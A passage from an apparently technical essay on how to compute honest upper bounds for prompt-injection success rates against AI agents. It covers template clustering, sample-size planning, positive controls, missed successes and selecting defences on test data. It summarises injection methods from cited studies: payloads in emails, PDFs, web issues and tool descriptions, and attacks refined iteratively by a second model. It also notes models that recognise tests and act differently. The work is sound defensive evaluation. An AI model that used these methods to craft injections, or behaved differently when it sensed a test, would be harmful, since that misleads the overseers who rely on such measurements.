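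Dinu and Zeba (2026) describe this limitation of their own method in *Cortex*, a study of a control layer for coding agents. They calculate intervals for attack success with a bootstrap that resamples whole cases. When all clusters have identical values, they write, the result is a point interval, "not evidence of zero population uncertainty". Their safety tests also included two harmless requests per agent to check for needless refusals, and four of the five agents refused neither. For zero refusals in two requests, Dinu and Zeba report a Wilson interval of 0% to 65.76%, while a bootstrap over the two requests would have given 0% to 0%.

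Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap are still unreliable after a first success. If one of the 600 attacks succeeds, they give one-sided 95% limits of about 0.43% and 0.5%, respectively. Both are below the exact limit of 0.79% for one success in 600 independent cases, even though the two methods are meant to allow for correlation and the exact limit ignores it. Counting templates instead of attacks gives one success in 20 and a limit of 21.6%. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap become reliable only when successes occur in many different templates.

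### When cases share both a template and a user task

The calculations so far assume that a case is correlated only with other cases that use its template. This assumption fails if the team wrote 30 scenarios (combinations of user task, attacker goal and place of injection) and used each one with all 20 templates. A scenario that makes the assistant more likely to follow injected instructions may then produce successes under many templates. Statisticians call templates and scenarios crossed factors when every template is used with every scenario.

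The design effect extends naturally to crossed factors. Each case shares its template with 29 other cases and its scenario with 19 others, so for a claim about new templates in new scenarios,

design effect = 1 + 29 × ρ(template) + 19 × ρ(scenario)

Here ρ(template) is the correlation between two cases that share only a template, and ρ(scenario) is the correlation between two that share only a scenario. If both are 0.1, the design effect is 5.8, so the 600 cases carry as much information as 103 independent cases, and the bound is 2.9%. Accounting only for shared templates would give a bound of 1.9%.

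If the claim covers only the 30 listed scenarios, the team can leave out the scenario term. It then needs the correlation between cases with the same template after removing the average differences between scenarios.

Nguyen and colleagues report a test of Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to resist injections, on all 400 combinations of 20 attacks and 20 tasks. The attacks succeeded against the larger version 7.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 10.8%. Nguyen and colleagues calculated this interval with Wilson's formula, treating the 400 runs as independent, which is reasonable for a claim about those 400 combinations. For a claim about other tasks, a correlation of 0.12 between runs with the same task gives a design effect of 3.3 and widens the interval to between 4.2% and 13.9%. Any correlation between runs with the same attack would widen it further.

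#### When a few user tasks recur in many cases

Scenarios may themselves share parts. If the 30 scenarios contain only five user tasks, each task appears in 120 of the 600 cases. Suppose that sharing a template adds 0.1 to the correlation between two cases, sharing a user task adds 0.12, and sharing both adds 0.22. The design effect is then

1 + 29 × 0.1 + 119 × 0.12 = 18.2

The 600 cases provide as much information as 33 independent ones, and the bound is 8.7%. Most of the reduction in effective sample size comes from the user tasks, though the team may have considered the templates the main source of correlation. The factor with the fewest values has the largest clusters, so a modest correlation within those clusters reduces the effective sample size more than a similar correlation in another factor.

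The effective sample size is also a worse approximation with so few user tasks. For the five tasks alone, it gives a bound of 7.3% at a correlation of 0.12, but some patterns with that correlation have a bound as high as 9.5%. The team can't check whether 0.12 is right for its assistant. Without a known correlation, it has to use the number of user tasks as the sample size, and five trials with no successful injections give a bound of 45%.

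The bound that needs no value for the correlation is more useful when the team has 30 distinct scenarios. The team can then pick 20 cases so that no two share a template or a scenario, as with the 27 cases from AgentDojo. The 13.9% bound is then also valid for new templates in new scenarios, if the templates and scenarios are both drawn at random.

#### Simulating a crossed benchmark

For a bound between these extremes, the team can simulate the benchmark. Crossed factors have no simple formula for the probability of a clean result, but a model can give every template and every scenario its own random effect on the chance of success. The calculation takes four steps:

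1. Choose a mean success rate and how much templates and scenarios vary.
2. Draw 20 template effects and 30 scenario effects, and simulate all 600 outcomes.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times and record how often no attack succeeds.
4. Adjust the mean success rate until 5% of the simulated benchmarks are clean.

The final mean success rate is the upper bound for the chosen amounts of variation. The team can first test the model by running the same simulation for an agent with some successes and comparing how the real and simulated successes are distributed over templates and scenarios. If the real successes fall in fewer templates than the simulated ones, the model underestimates the correlation, and its bound for the hardened agent is likely to be too low.

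## Choosing how many templates, cases and repeat runs to use

Once a team has run its benchmark, it has to accept whatever bound its 20 templates allow. Before the test, it can choose the bound it wants to claim and look for the smallest design that could support it. It also has to consider how often a good agent would pass, because a design that requires a clean result is of little use if good agents rarely produce one.

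### How many successes to allow

Suppose the limit is 1% and every case is an independent trial. A test of 299 cases supports the claim that the true rate is below the limit only if no attack succeeds. For an agent with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, the probability of that is 0.998^299, or 55%, so the agent fails the test almost half the time.

A larger test that allows a few successes is much fairer to such an agent. Each design in the table passes an agent with a true rate of 1% no more than 5% of the time:

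| Cases | Successes allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

Going from 55% to 93% takes about 2.6 times as many cases. In all four designs, an agent at half the limit is more likely to fail than to pass.

If a test allows no successful injections, an agent with a true success rate of p passes n attempts with a probability of about e^(−np). The team chooses n so that this probability is 0.05 when p equals the limit, which makes the chance of passing about 0.05^(true rate / limit). An agent whose true rate is a fifth of the limit therefore passes about 55% of the time (0.05^0.2), whether the limit is 1% or 0.01%. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a true rate of about a fifty-eighth of the limit.

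Manufacturers have the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of parts. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a plan as a pair (n, c), where n is the sample size and c is the acceptance number, the most defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The inspector can find the pair by choosing two points on the operating characteristic curve, which gives the chance of passing for every true defect rate. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that the plan can protect the customer from bad batches and the supplier from the rejection of good ones. If an agent with a 1% injection success rate should pass at most 5% of the time and one with a 0.2% rate should pass at least 95% of the time, the smallest plan is 913 cases with up to four successful injections allowed.

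Some proposed rules for testing agents can easily accept a weak agent or reject a much better one. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for building agents from written specifications, recommends running each high-risk test 50 times and accepting no failures. Fifty clean runs give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate for that test, and an agent that fails it 1% of the time would have a 61% chance of passing. A much better agent, with a failure rate of 0.1% on each of 20 such tests, would pass all of them only 37% of the time. For standard tests, the paper recommends ten runs with at least nine passes, but one failure in ten gives an upper bound of 39%.

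*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting agents after changes, adds an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail, to distinguish an agent that is probably too weak from a test that is too small to tell. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. The framework uses a two-sided 95% Wilson interval, so showing that an agent resists at least 99% of attacks takes 381 cases with no successful attacks. With one to seven successful attacks in 381 cases, the verdict is inconclusive, and with eight or more the agent fails.

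### Why the allowance has to come first

A team with an inconclusive result will want to run more cases, but doing so makes a wrong pass more likely. If the team extends a test from 299 cases to 473 after one success, the chance of wrongly passing an agent with a 1% success rate rises from 5% to 7.6%. If it can also continue to 628 and then 773 cases, and claims the limit at any stage where the number of successes is within the table's allowance, the chance rises to 10.7%. The team therefore has to fix both the number of cases and the allowance before the test.

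A team can plan for an extension if it makes the first stage stricter. For example, it could run 350 cases and claim the limit if no attack succeeds. If exactly one does, it runs 164 more cases and claims the limit only if no attack succeeds in those. An agent with a 1% rate passes this plan 4.99% of the time. An agent with a 0.2% rate passes 75% of the time, almost as often as it would under a single-stage plan with 473 cases and one success allowed, but the two-stage plan uses about 407 cases on average for that agent.

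*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes sampling each prompt until the estimated failure rate settles, usually after 20 to 50 samples. This can save money when failures are common. On a hardened agent, the estimate stays at 0% from the first sample through the tenth, so a stopping rule based only on the estimate would end sampling almost immediately.

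Unplanned cases are still worth reporting separately. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) has a main set of 793 test episodes and a further 158 in which the attacks became harder as the agent resisted. No attack succeeded in those 158, so adding them would have lowered the bound. The paper excludes them from its main results because their difficulty followed a different procedure that wasn't preregistered.

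### Many templates or many runs

When cases share templates, the team also has to decide how to divide them. Three designs give these bounds after a clean result:

| Design | Runs | Beta-binomial bound, ρ = 0.1 | Highest bound for any pattern, ρ = 0.1 | Beta-binomial bound, ρ = 0.5 | Bound with no assumed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates × 30 cases | 600 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
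| 20 templates × 300 cases | 6,000 | 0.46% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| 200 templates × 3 cases | 600 | 0.55% | 0.60% | 0.81% | 1.5% |

At a correlation of 0.1, 600 runs over 200 templates do nearly as well as 6,000 runs over 20. The 600 runs do much better if the correlation is higher or the successes don't follow a beta distribution. With three cases per template, the bound hardly depends on which pattern of success the team assumes, which is a big advantage when the team can't tell from a clean result which pattern is right.

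Adding cases under the same templates eventually stops helping, because the effective sample size with k templates can't exceed k/ρ, however many cases each template has. For 20 templates at ρ = 0.1, the limit is 200 independent cases. Thirty cases per template already give an effective sample size of 154, and 300 per template raise it only to 194. The 200 templates with three cases each give 500.

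Allowing a few successes is awkward in clustered tests because one weak template can easily produce more than three. The team can instead count templates with at least one success. It could then use 473 templates and allow one to succeed, whether in one case or in every case.

### What a new template costs

More templates are better if they cost nothing, but a new attack wording usually takes much more work than another run. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested attacks that try to make an agent leak a secret. They rewrote one successful attack in five ways, and the versions succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time against GPT-4o. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have found a working one 96% of the time. But when Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new attacks from scratch, all 130 runs failed. (They report an upper limit of 2.9% for these runs. For a claim about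 other newly written attacks, the sample size is 13 and the bound is 20.6%.)

On a larger scale, 464 people in a public competition made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, an average of nearly 600 per person (Dziemian, 2026).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a cost model for coding benchmarks that also works here. If a template costs t and a run costs r, then k templates with m cases each cost k(t + mr). For a fixed budget, the effective sample size is largest when

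m = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × t/r )

If writing a template costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of cases per template is 15 at ρ = 0.1 and 5 at ρ = 0.5. The invented benchmark's 30 cases per template would be the best choice at ρ = 0.1 if writing a template cost as much as 100 runs.

Working back from a limit of 1% at ρ = 0.1, the team can compare the full cost of designs that allow no successes. The costs are in runs, with each template costing 25:

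| Cases per template | Templates needed, beta-binomial | Total cost | Templates needed, any pattern | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 7,774 | 299 | 7,774 |
| 3 | 110 | 3,080 | 121 | 3,388 |
| 15 | 33 | 1,320 | 49 | 1,960 |
| 30 | 22 | 1,210 | 41 | 2,255 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,250 | 33 | 10,725 |

The cheapest designs have 15 to 30 cases per template, so the invented benchmark's ratio of cases to templates isn't unreasonable. But these designs are cheap only because the team assumed a correlation of 0.1. The design in the first row needs no assumption about the correlation and costs about six times as much. If templates cost less, spreading the runs over more of them quickly becomes attractive. The design with 200 templates and 600 runs is cheaper than the one with 20 templates and 6,000 runs whenever a template costs less than 30 runs.

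Rewording an existing template is a middle option between rerunning it and writing a new one. The range from 0% to 100% in Rahman and Kim's experiment shows that a rewording can be much more informative than another run of the same text. The rewordings still share the original template's trick, so supporting a claim about other tricks requires templates that use those tricks.

### What repeat runs of the same case add

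A model can respond differently to the same attack each time, so repeat runs on the listed cases can reveal successes that a single run misses. An attack that works in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of going unnoticed in one run, but only a 12% chance of going unnoticed in all 20 of 20 runs. This is also why CAISI found more successes when it tried each attack 25 times. Repeats don't add attack wordings, goals or user tasks.

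How much the outcome varies between repeat runs depends on the system. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) ran 510 injection cases three times, with five calls per case each time. In 506 of the cases, the model chose the attacker's target equally often in every run, and the average probabilities for each case correlated above 0.998 between runs. The second and third runs took 5,100 calls and gave almost exactly the same results as the first.

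*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated only 60 of its 155 cases, running each three times, so that it could test more agents. The number of successes varied by at most one across the runs in 27 of 30 categories, but this is limited evidence of stability because the categories averaged only two cases each. The count changed at least once in 14 categories.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeat runs help, running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of problems divided by this correlation, so even unlimited repeats would help at most as much as adding about a third more problems. Compared with a single run per problem, they would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%.

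Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 listed ones. These figures are for coding at a low temperature, and repeat runs would help more if the model sampled more randomly.

#### When 1,000 prompts become 5,000 observations

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) study how chance affects jailbreak results. In their appendix, they describe 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculate Wilson intervals with a sample size of 5,000. Each seed starts a new search for a successful attack, which can produce new wording for the same harmful request.

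For a claim about other requests, the sample size is 1,000. If all the attacks had failed, the upper bound would have been 0.30% with 1,000 observations and 0.06% with 5,000. With a correlation as high as the one Zhou and colleagues found, the 5,000 results would give about as much information as 1,260 independent ones.

Even the 1,000 is doubtful. Elsewhere, Monteuuis and colleagues attribute large differences between seeds to their "small 10-prompt evaluation set", in which one changed result moves the rate by ten percentage points. With ten requests and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate for other requests would be 26%, however many seeds were used.

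The paper also shows why a team has to say which part of the test it repeats. Monteuuis and colleagues asked a judge model for up to ten verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful", which lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The reduction disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the repeats had mostly measured the judge's randomness.

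A rule that requires an attack to succeed in every run is also unsuitable for an upper bound on injections. An attack that works in half of all runs is extremely dangerous, but it would meet a ten-out-of-ten rule only about once in a thousand tests.

Setting the agent's temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeat runs either. In the same paper, ten answers to each of 20 harmless prompts at temperature zero were exact matches 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

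#### Repeating only some of the cases

If the claim is about a fixed list, a team can repeat only a random subset of it. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. They choose all of these runs before seeing any results. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much. On recorded results, this design gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

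The gain may not carry over to success rates near zero. With no successes and no disagreements, the simpler of their intervals would reach about 1%, while the exact two-sided limit for 1,100 runs drawn at random from the 4,400 is about 0.3%.

When the budget also has to cover different wordings of the questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends measuring the sources of variation in a pilot. In its example, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all 200 questions before adding wordings. The order could be different for injection tests, because wordings matter so much.

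### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur proposes a different way to choose the sample size. The evaluator names an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then asks how strongly the result favours the acceptable rate, rather than which rates a clean result would rule out.

Call the unacceptable rate p and the acceptable rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. The probability of n clean independent cases is (1 − p)^n at the first rate and (1 − rp)^n at the second. A clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by the ratio of the two:

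((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

For 1% against 0.5%, this ratio is 0.99497 per case. It falls to a half after 138 clean cases, a tenth after 458 and a hundredth after 915. So 138 clean cases halve the odds of the 1% rate, whatever a reader believed before the test. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 33%, while one who thought the 1% rate nine times as likely would lower it only from 90% to 82%.

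Kaur derives the required shift in the odds from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe agent is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the evaluator should deploy only when the odds that the agent has the unacceptable rate are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, this takes 915 clean cases. An evaluator who already thinks the acceptable rate is nine times as likely as the unacceptable one needs 478.

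Allowing some successes is also reasonable under this criterion. With 520 cases, an agent at 1% would have 5.2 successes on average and one at 0.5% would have 2.6. A single success is below either average, so it still lowers the odds of the 1% rate against the 0.5% rate by a factor of about seven, compared with about 14 for no successes.

A result with no successful injections shifts the odds less when cases share templates. If 600 cases are independent, such a result divides the odds that the success rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 20. Under the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.1, it divides them by about 15 if the 600 cases come from 200 templates, and by only about four if they come from 20.

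#### What depends on the pair of rates

The number of cases depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are:

| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Cases to halve the odds | Cases to cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 687 | 2,281 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 77 | 255 |
| 1% | 0% | 69 | 230 |

In the last row, the acceptable agent can never fail, so the criterion becomes the ordinary requirement that a clean result have at most a 10% probability when the rate is 1%. This is why the row needs 230 cases, the same number as a 1% limit at 90% confidence.

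An evaluator can make a small test look stronger by choosing a very low acceptable rate. A test with no successful injections always favours the lower of the two rates being compared, even if both are wrong. After 255 such cases, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.1% rate fall by a factor of ten, but the true rate could be 0.5%, which this comparison leaves out. The evaluator should state both rates before the test and report them with the result.

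### Rates too low for any affordable benchmark

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so each clean case changes the logarithm of the odds by about −p(1 − r). To multiply the odds by a factor τ (a half or a tenth, for example), the test needs

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r))

If r stays the same, a rate one tenth as high needs ten times as many cases. Halving the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes 138 cases with no successful injections. It takes 1,386 such cases for 0.1% against 0.05%, and 13,862 for 0.01% against 0.005%.

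The same formula gives the lowest rate that a budget can address. If the evaluator can afford at most N independent cases, the unacceptable rate has to be at least

p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 cases and r = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds only for rates above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, and can cut them tenfold only for rates above about 0.0046%. At a rate of one in 72,000, an agent that read a million malicious messages a year would still follow about 14 of them.

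The limit depends on the number of independent trials, so it is much higher for claims about untried templates. If a team can test only 200 templates, adding more runs can't cut the odds tenfold for any rate below about 2.3% per template unless the team assumes a correlation.

Kaur's limit depends on the scoring rule and on how well the test separates acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. If the checker also counts partial compliance, the measured rate is higher and may be high enough to test, but the claim is then about a different event. A stronger method of attack helps if it succeeds much more often against unacceptable agents than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable agents and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that an agent is unacceptable by nine. If the success rates were 0.1%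 and 0.05% per case, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 cases without a successful attack to reduce the odds as much.

In that calculation, the whole campaign is one trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the agent's response to the last, produces one observation. To get a second, the team has to start again with a different expert or a new random seed, without using anything from the first campaign.

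## Checking that each failed attack counts as evidence

A benchmark records a failed attack whenever its checker finds no success, and every bound so far assumes that the agent resisted in these cases. But some recorded failures may not be evidence of resistance. The agent may never have read the injected text, or it may have followed the text but lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task. The attack may not work on any agent, or the checker may have missed a success.

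### Attacks the agent never read

Suppose the office assistant finished its task without opening the injected email or file in 200 of the 600 cases. It never read the injection in those cases, so the sample size for measuring its response to injections is 400, and the independent-case bound rises from 0.50% to 0.75%. The number of templates can also fall. If the unread cases include every case of six templates, perhaps because those templates appear only in PDF attachments, 14 templates remain and the bound for untried templates rises from 13.9% to 19.3%.

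A team can find the attacks an agent never read by putting a unique code in each attack text and searching the logs for it. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tracked such codes through four stages: the agent reads the code (exposed), the agent writes it to a shared memory (persisted), a second agent reads it there (relayed), and it appears in an outgoing message (executed).

When the injections arrived as ordinary text, all five models were exposed in every attacked run. When the injections were in PDFs and there was no defence, neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor GPT-5-mini included the code in an outgoing message in any of its six attacked runs. Claude Haiku opened the PDF every time, but the code never appeared in the summary it wrote to memory. GPT-5-mini never called the PDF tool, so it also failed every user task. The attack success rate is 0 out of 6 for both models, but only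 Claude Haiku's result is evidence of resistance. Wang and Zhang left GPT-5-mini out of the rest of their PDF analysis.

Benchmark designers can prevent many of these empty failures. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote down the tool calls that solve each user task, which lets them place injections in data the agent has to read. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web agents, plants injections in places such as GitLab issues. But one of its user tasks is to post a stock comment, which an agent can do without reading the issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced this task with one where the agent has to choose between two comments based on what the issue describes.

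Runs that end early need the same check. *Heads of Security* (2026) stops a run if it exceeds 12,288 tokens (word fragments) in total, or 8,192 in a single model call, and scores both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. A limit is necessary, but an agent that often exceeds it will look more secure than it is. Papers should report the number of such runs alongside the success rate.

An attack the agent never reads can still count as evidence. An agent that declines to open a suspicious attachment has defended itself, and the masking method deliberately hides untrusted parts of a page from the agent. All 600 cases therefore count toward a claim about attacks sent to the agent, as long as it would leave the same kinds of content unread in real use, but only the 400 it read count toward a claim about attacks it reads.

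### Agents too weak to finish the attack

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They attribute this to weak models often failing at the attacker's task even after the injection has hijacked them. Evtimov and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in web agents. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often couldn't complete the attacker's goal, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". A low bound on the attack success rate that depends on such failures can become wrong when the developer switches to a better model.

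An agent may appear to resist an injection only because following it is too much work, even if the agent has the skill to do so. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, point out that the user tasks in WASP take one or two steps, while some of the attacker's goals need many steps on several pages. The paper therefore varies the effort, using goals that the agent can reach on the same page, one page away or several pages away, as well as a goal that requires only a click on a link. An agent that falls for the short attacks is vulnerable even if it resists the long ones.

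Another correction is to count an attack as successful once it hijacks the agent, meaning that the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's, even if the agent never completes the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this for its WASP results. Every completed attack starts with a hijacking, so an upper bound on the hijacking rate is also an upper bound on the rate of completed attacks. This bound also holds for an agent that is better at completing tasks, provided that attacks hijack that agent no more often.

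A team can also give the assistant the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. If the assistant can't forward the invoices when its own user asks, a failed injection with that goal is weak evidence about whether it would obey an attacker.

### Successes the checker missed

If the checker recognises 80% of real successes, the measured rate is at least 0.8 times the true rate, so the team has to divide its upper bound by 0.8. The bound that treats the 600 cases as independent rises from 0.50% to 0.62%, and the bound based on 20 templates rises from 13.9% to 17.4%. If the assistant also read only 400 of the 600 attacks, the first bound rises to 0.93%.

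*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on exact yes-or-no rules, such as matching a string or a tool call. These rules are consistent but can be too narrow. A rule that checks for an email to the attacker's address would miss an attack that made the assistant copy invoices to a public folder instead.

The 80% must be measured on successes that people have confirmed by reading the logs. Suppose they confirm 40 successes on a vulnerable agent and the checker finds 32 of them. The estimate is 80%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is about 67%, and dividing by 67% instead of 80% raises the bound from 0.62% to 0.75%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound is guaranteed to have only 90% confidence.

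Checkers can also count successes that the injection didn't cause. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's toolset even if the agent hadn't selected them, then counted any call to those tools as a successful attack. When GPT-4o chose its own tools, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%. This error can't lower the measured success rate, but it can make weak attacks look strong, and an evaluator might then trust a clean result against them.

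### Attacks that work on no agent

One of the four text scenarios in Wang and Zhang's study told the agent to raise its own access rights before taking a forbidden action. This attack succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across five models, although every attack in the other three scenarios succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. Wang and Zhang attribute the low rate mainly to the attack's openly hostile wording, not to resistance in the models. Zero successes against a hardened agent in this scenario would therefore be almost no evidence that the hardening works.

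Whole benchmarks can decay in the same way. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that InjecAgent's enhanced attacks worked on an undefended GPT-4o only 3.8% of the time, or in about 40 of 1,054 cases. Two defences brought the rate down to 0%. If every case is counted as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.28% across the whole benchmark, but 7.2% for the attacks that work on the undefended model.

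Under Kaur's criterion, a failed attack is informative only if the attack succeeds more often on unsafe agents than on safe ones. An attack that never works fails on both, so its failure doesn't help tell them apart.

### Running a positive control

A positive control is an agent known to be vulnerable, on which the team runs the same attacks to show that they can succeed. The procedure has five steps:

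1. Choose the control. The same assistant with its defences switched off is usually best, because it has the same tools and similar skills.
2. Run every case on it, preferably several times, to catch attacks that work only occasionally.
3. Run the same tasks without injections, to find behaviour that the checker would count as a success anyway.
4. List the cases in which the injection caused a success, and fix this list before testing the hardened agent.
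5. Run every case on the hardened agent, and report the result for the listed cases next to the result for all of them.

The older version of the office assistant could serve as the control. Two of the 20 templates succeeded against it, in 15 cases each. If the new version resists all 600 attacks, it has resisted 30 that are known to work, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on their success rate if the cases are independent. For a claim about other working templates, the sample size is two and the bound is 78%. The team might still believe that the other 18 templates are dangerous, but to show this it would need an agent on which they succeed.

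In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), training reduced the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on the easiest AgentDojo tasks from 4.24% to 0.00%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 330 cases, in 14 of which the attack succeeded against the original model. If the cases are independent, zero successes in all 330 gives an upper bound of 0.90%, but zero in those 14 gives 19.3%. The original model completed only a quarter of the user tasks under attack, so some of the other 316 attacks may have failed because it lacked the skill to carry them out.

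If the existing attacks are too weak, the team has to strengthen them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* rewrote the original WASP attacks because they no longer succeeded against recent models. It did this partly by having a second model revise each attack for up to five rounds, using the reasoning of the undefended agent, Claude Sonnet 4, as feedback. The new attacks succeeded 17% of the time against that agent and 0% against the masked one. Seventeen per cent is only about two of the 12 attacks, which is thin evidence, although the paper rests its security claim mainly on the design of the defence. When the paper mislabelled one untrusted part of the page as safe, the success rate against the masked agent rose to 6%, so the attacks could exploit a gap in the masking.

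*ceLLMate* (2025) presents a sandbox that restricts what browser agents may do. As a control, it uses scripts that directly carry out the actions for 12 attacker goals, as an agent that always obeys the injection would. This tests whether the sandbox blocks the actions without having to fool a model first, but it can't test the model's own resistance.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) applies the idea to injection detectors. It counts a missed attack only after the attack has worked on a live model, and it subtracts the rate at which the model shows the same behaviour without an injection.

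#### When dropping cases biases the count

Excluding cases after seeing the results can hide real successes. If one of 600 independent attacks succeeds and the team then decides that the case was invalid, the bound falls from 0.79% to 0.50%. The team can avoid this problem by choosing which cases to count in advance, using only the control's results. If no attacks succeed against the hardened agent, counting only those cases can only raise the bound.

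But the restricted result covers only attacks that work on the control. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 6.8% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 74.6% against Gemini-3-Flash. A team that used GPT-4.1 as the control for Gemini-3-Flash would have excluded most of the attacks that work against Gemini-3-Flash. Testers should therefore run every case against the hardened agent and count any success, even if the same attack failed on the control.

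A control can also mislead if the control and the target react differently to being tested. Seip and colleagues noticed models reasoning that a web address on the local machine meant the site was a mock-up, so they replaced such addresses with realistic ones. Kaur warns that if the target behaves differently because it recognises the test, the success rate on the control makes the target's clean result look like stronger evidence than it is. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report the success rate on them.

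### Picking the best of 20 defences

Even when every failed attack is genuine, a measured success rate of 0% can result from selection. Suppose a team tests 20 defences, each with a true attack success rate of 1%, on 100 independent cases each. Each defence has a 37% chance of stopping every attack, so about seven of them will, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%. The team then picks one of these and reports its attack success rate as 0%. On another 100 cases, that defence would have a 63% chance of letting at least one attack through.

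The upper bound of 2.95% is still correct here, because the true rate is 1%. But if all 20 defences had a true rate of 3%, the winner's bound would be too low. Each defence would have only a 4.8% chance of a clean test, but the chance that at least one of them got one would be 62%.

To make 20 claims that are all correct with 95% confidence, the team can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each claim gets 0.25%, and the equation for a clean test becomes

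(1 − p)^n = 0.0025

The natural logarithm of 0.0025 is −5.99, so the rule of three's bound of 3/n becomes about 6/n. For 100 cases, the exact bound rises from 2.95% to 5.8%. The correction is valid even if the results are correlated, as they will be when all the defences face the same attacks.

| Defences tried | Approximate bound after a clean test | Clean cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
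| 1 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 5 | 4.6/n | 459 |
| 20 | 6.0/n | 597 |
| 100 | 7.6/n | 757 |

If the office assistant was the best of 20 versions, read only 400 of the 600 attacks, and was scored by a checker that finds 80% of successes, the bound assuming independent cases rises from 0.50% to 1.9%.

The correction depends on how many defences the team tried, including any it didn't publish. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list six defences with attack success rates between 0% and 1.3% on AgentDojo, but readers can't tell how many variants the defences' developers tried and abandoned. Anyone who picks a defence because of its score, or relies on all 20 limits at once, needs the correction. A customer who chose a product before seeing any results doesn't need it for that product.

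Testing the winner again on new cases usually takes fewer runs. With the correction, supporting a 1% limit for any of 20 defences takes 597 cases per defence, or 11,940 runs in total. Running 100 cases on each defence and then 299 new ones on the winner takes 2,299 runs. The ordinary rule of three applies to the second test, as long as the team leaves the winner's first 100 cases out of the count.

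### Tuning a defence on the test cases

The confidence bound assumes that the team chose the defence without using the test results, so it no longer applies if a developer keeps changing the defence until no attack in the benchmark succeeds. In the extreme case, a filter that blocks the exact wording of the 20 templates would allow 0 successful attacks out of 600 but may offer no protection against a twenty-first template.

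The remedy is to set templates aside before work on the defence starts. Splitting the 600 cases at random isn't enough, because nearly all of the 20 templates would appear in both halves. If the team tunes on ten templates and tests on the other ten, a test with no successful attacks gives an upper bound of 25.9% for untried templates. Once the team changes the defence in response to a successful attack from the test templates, those templates become tuning data and the team needs new ones. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, partly because developers can train on anything public.

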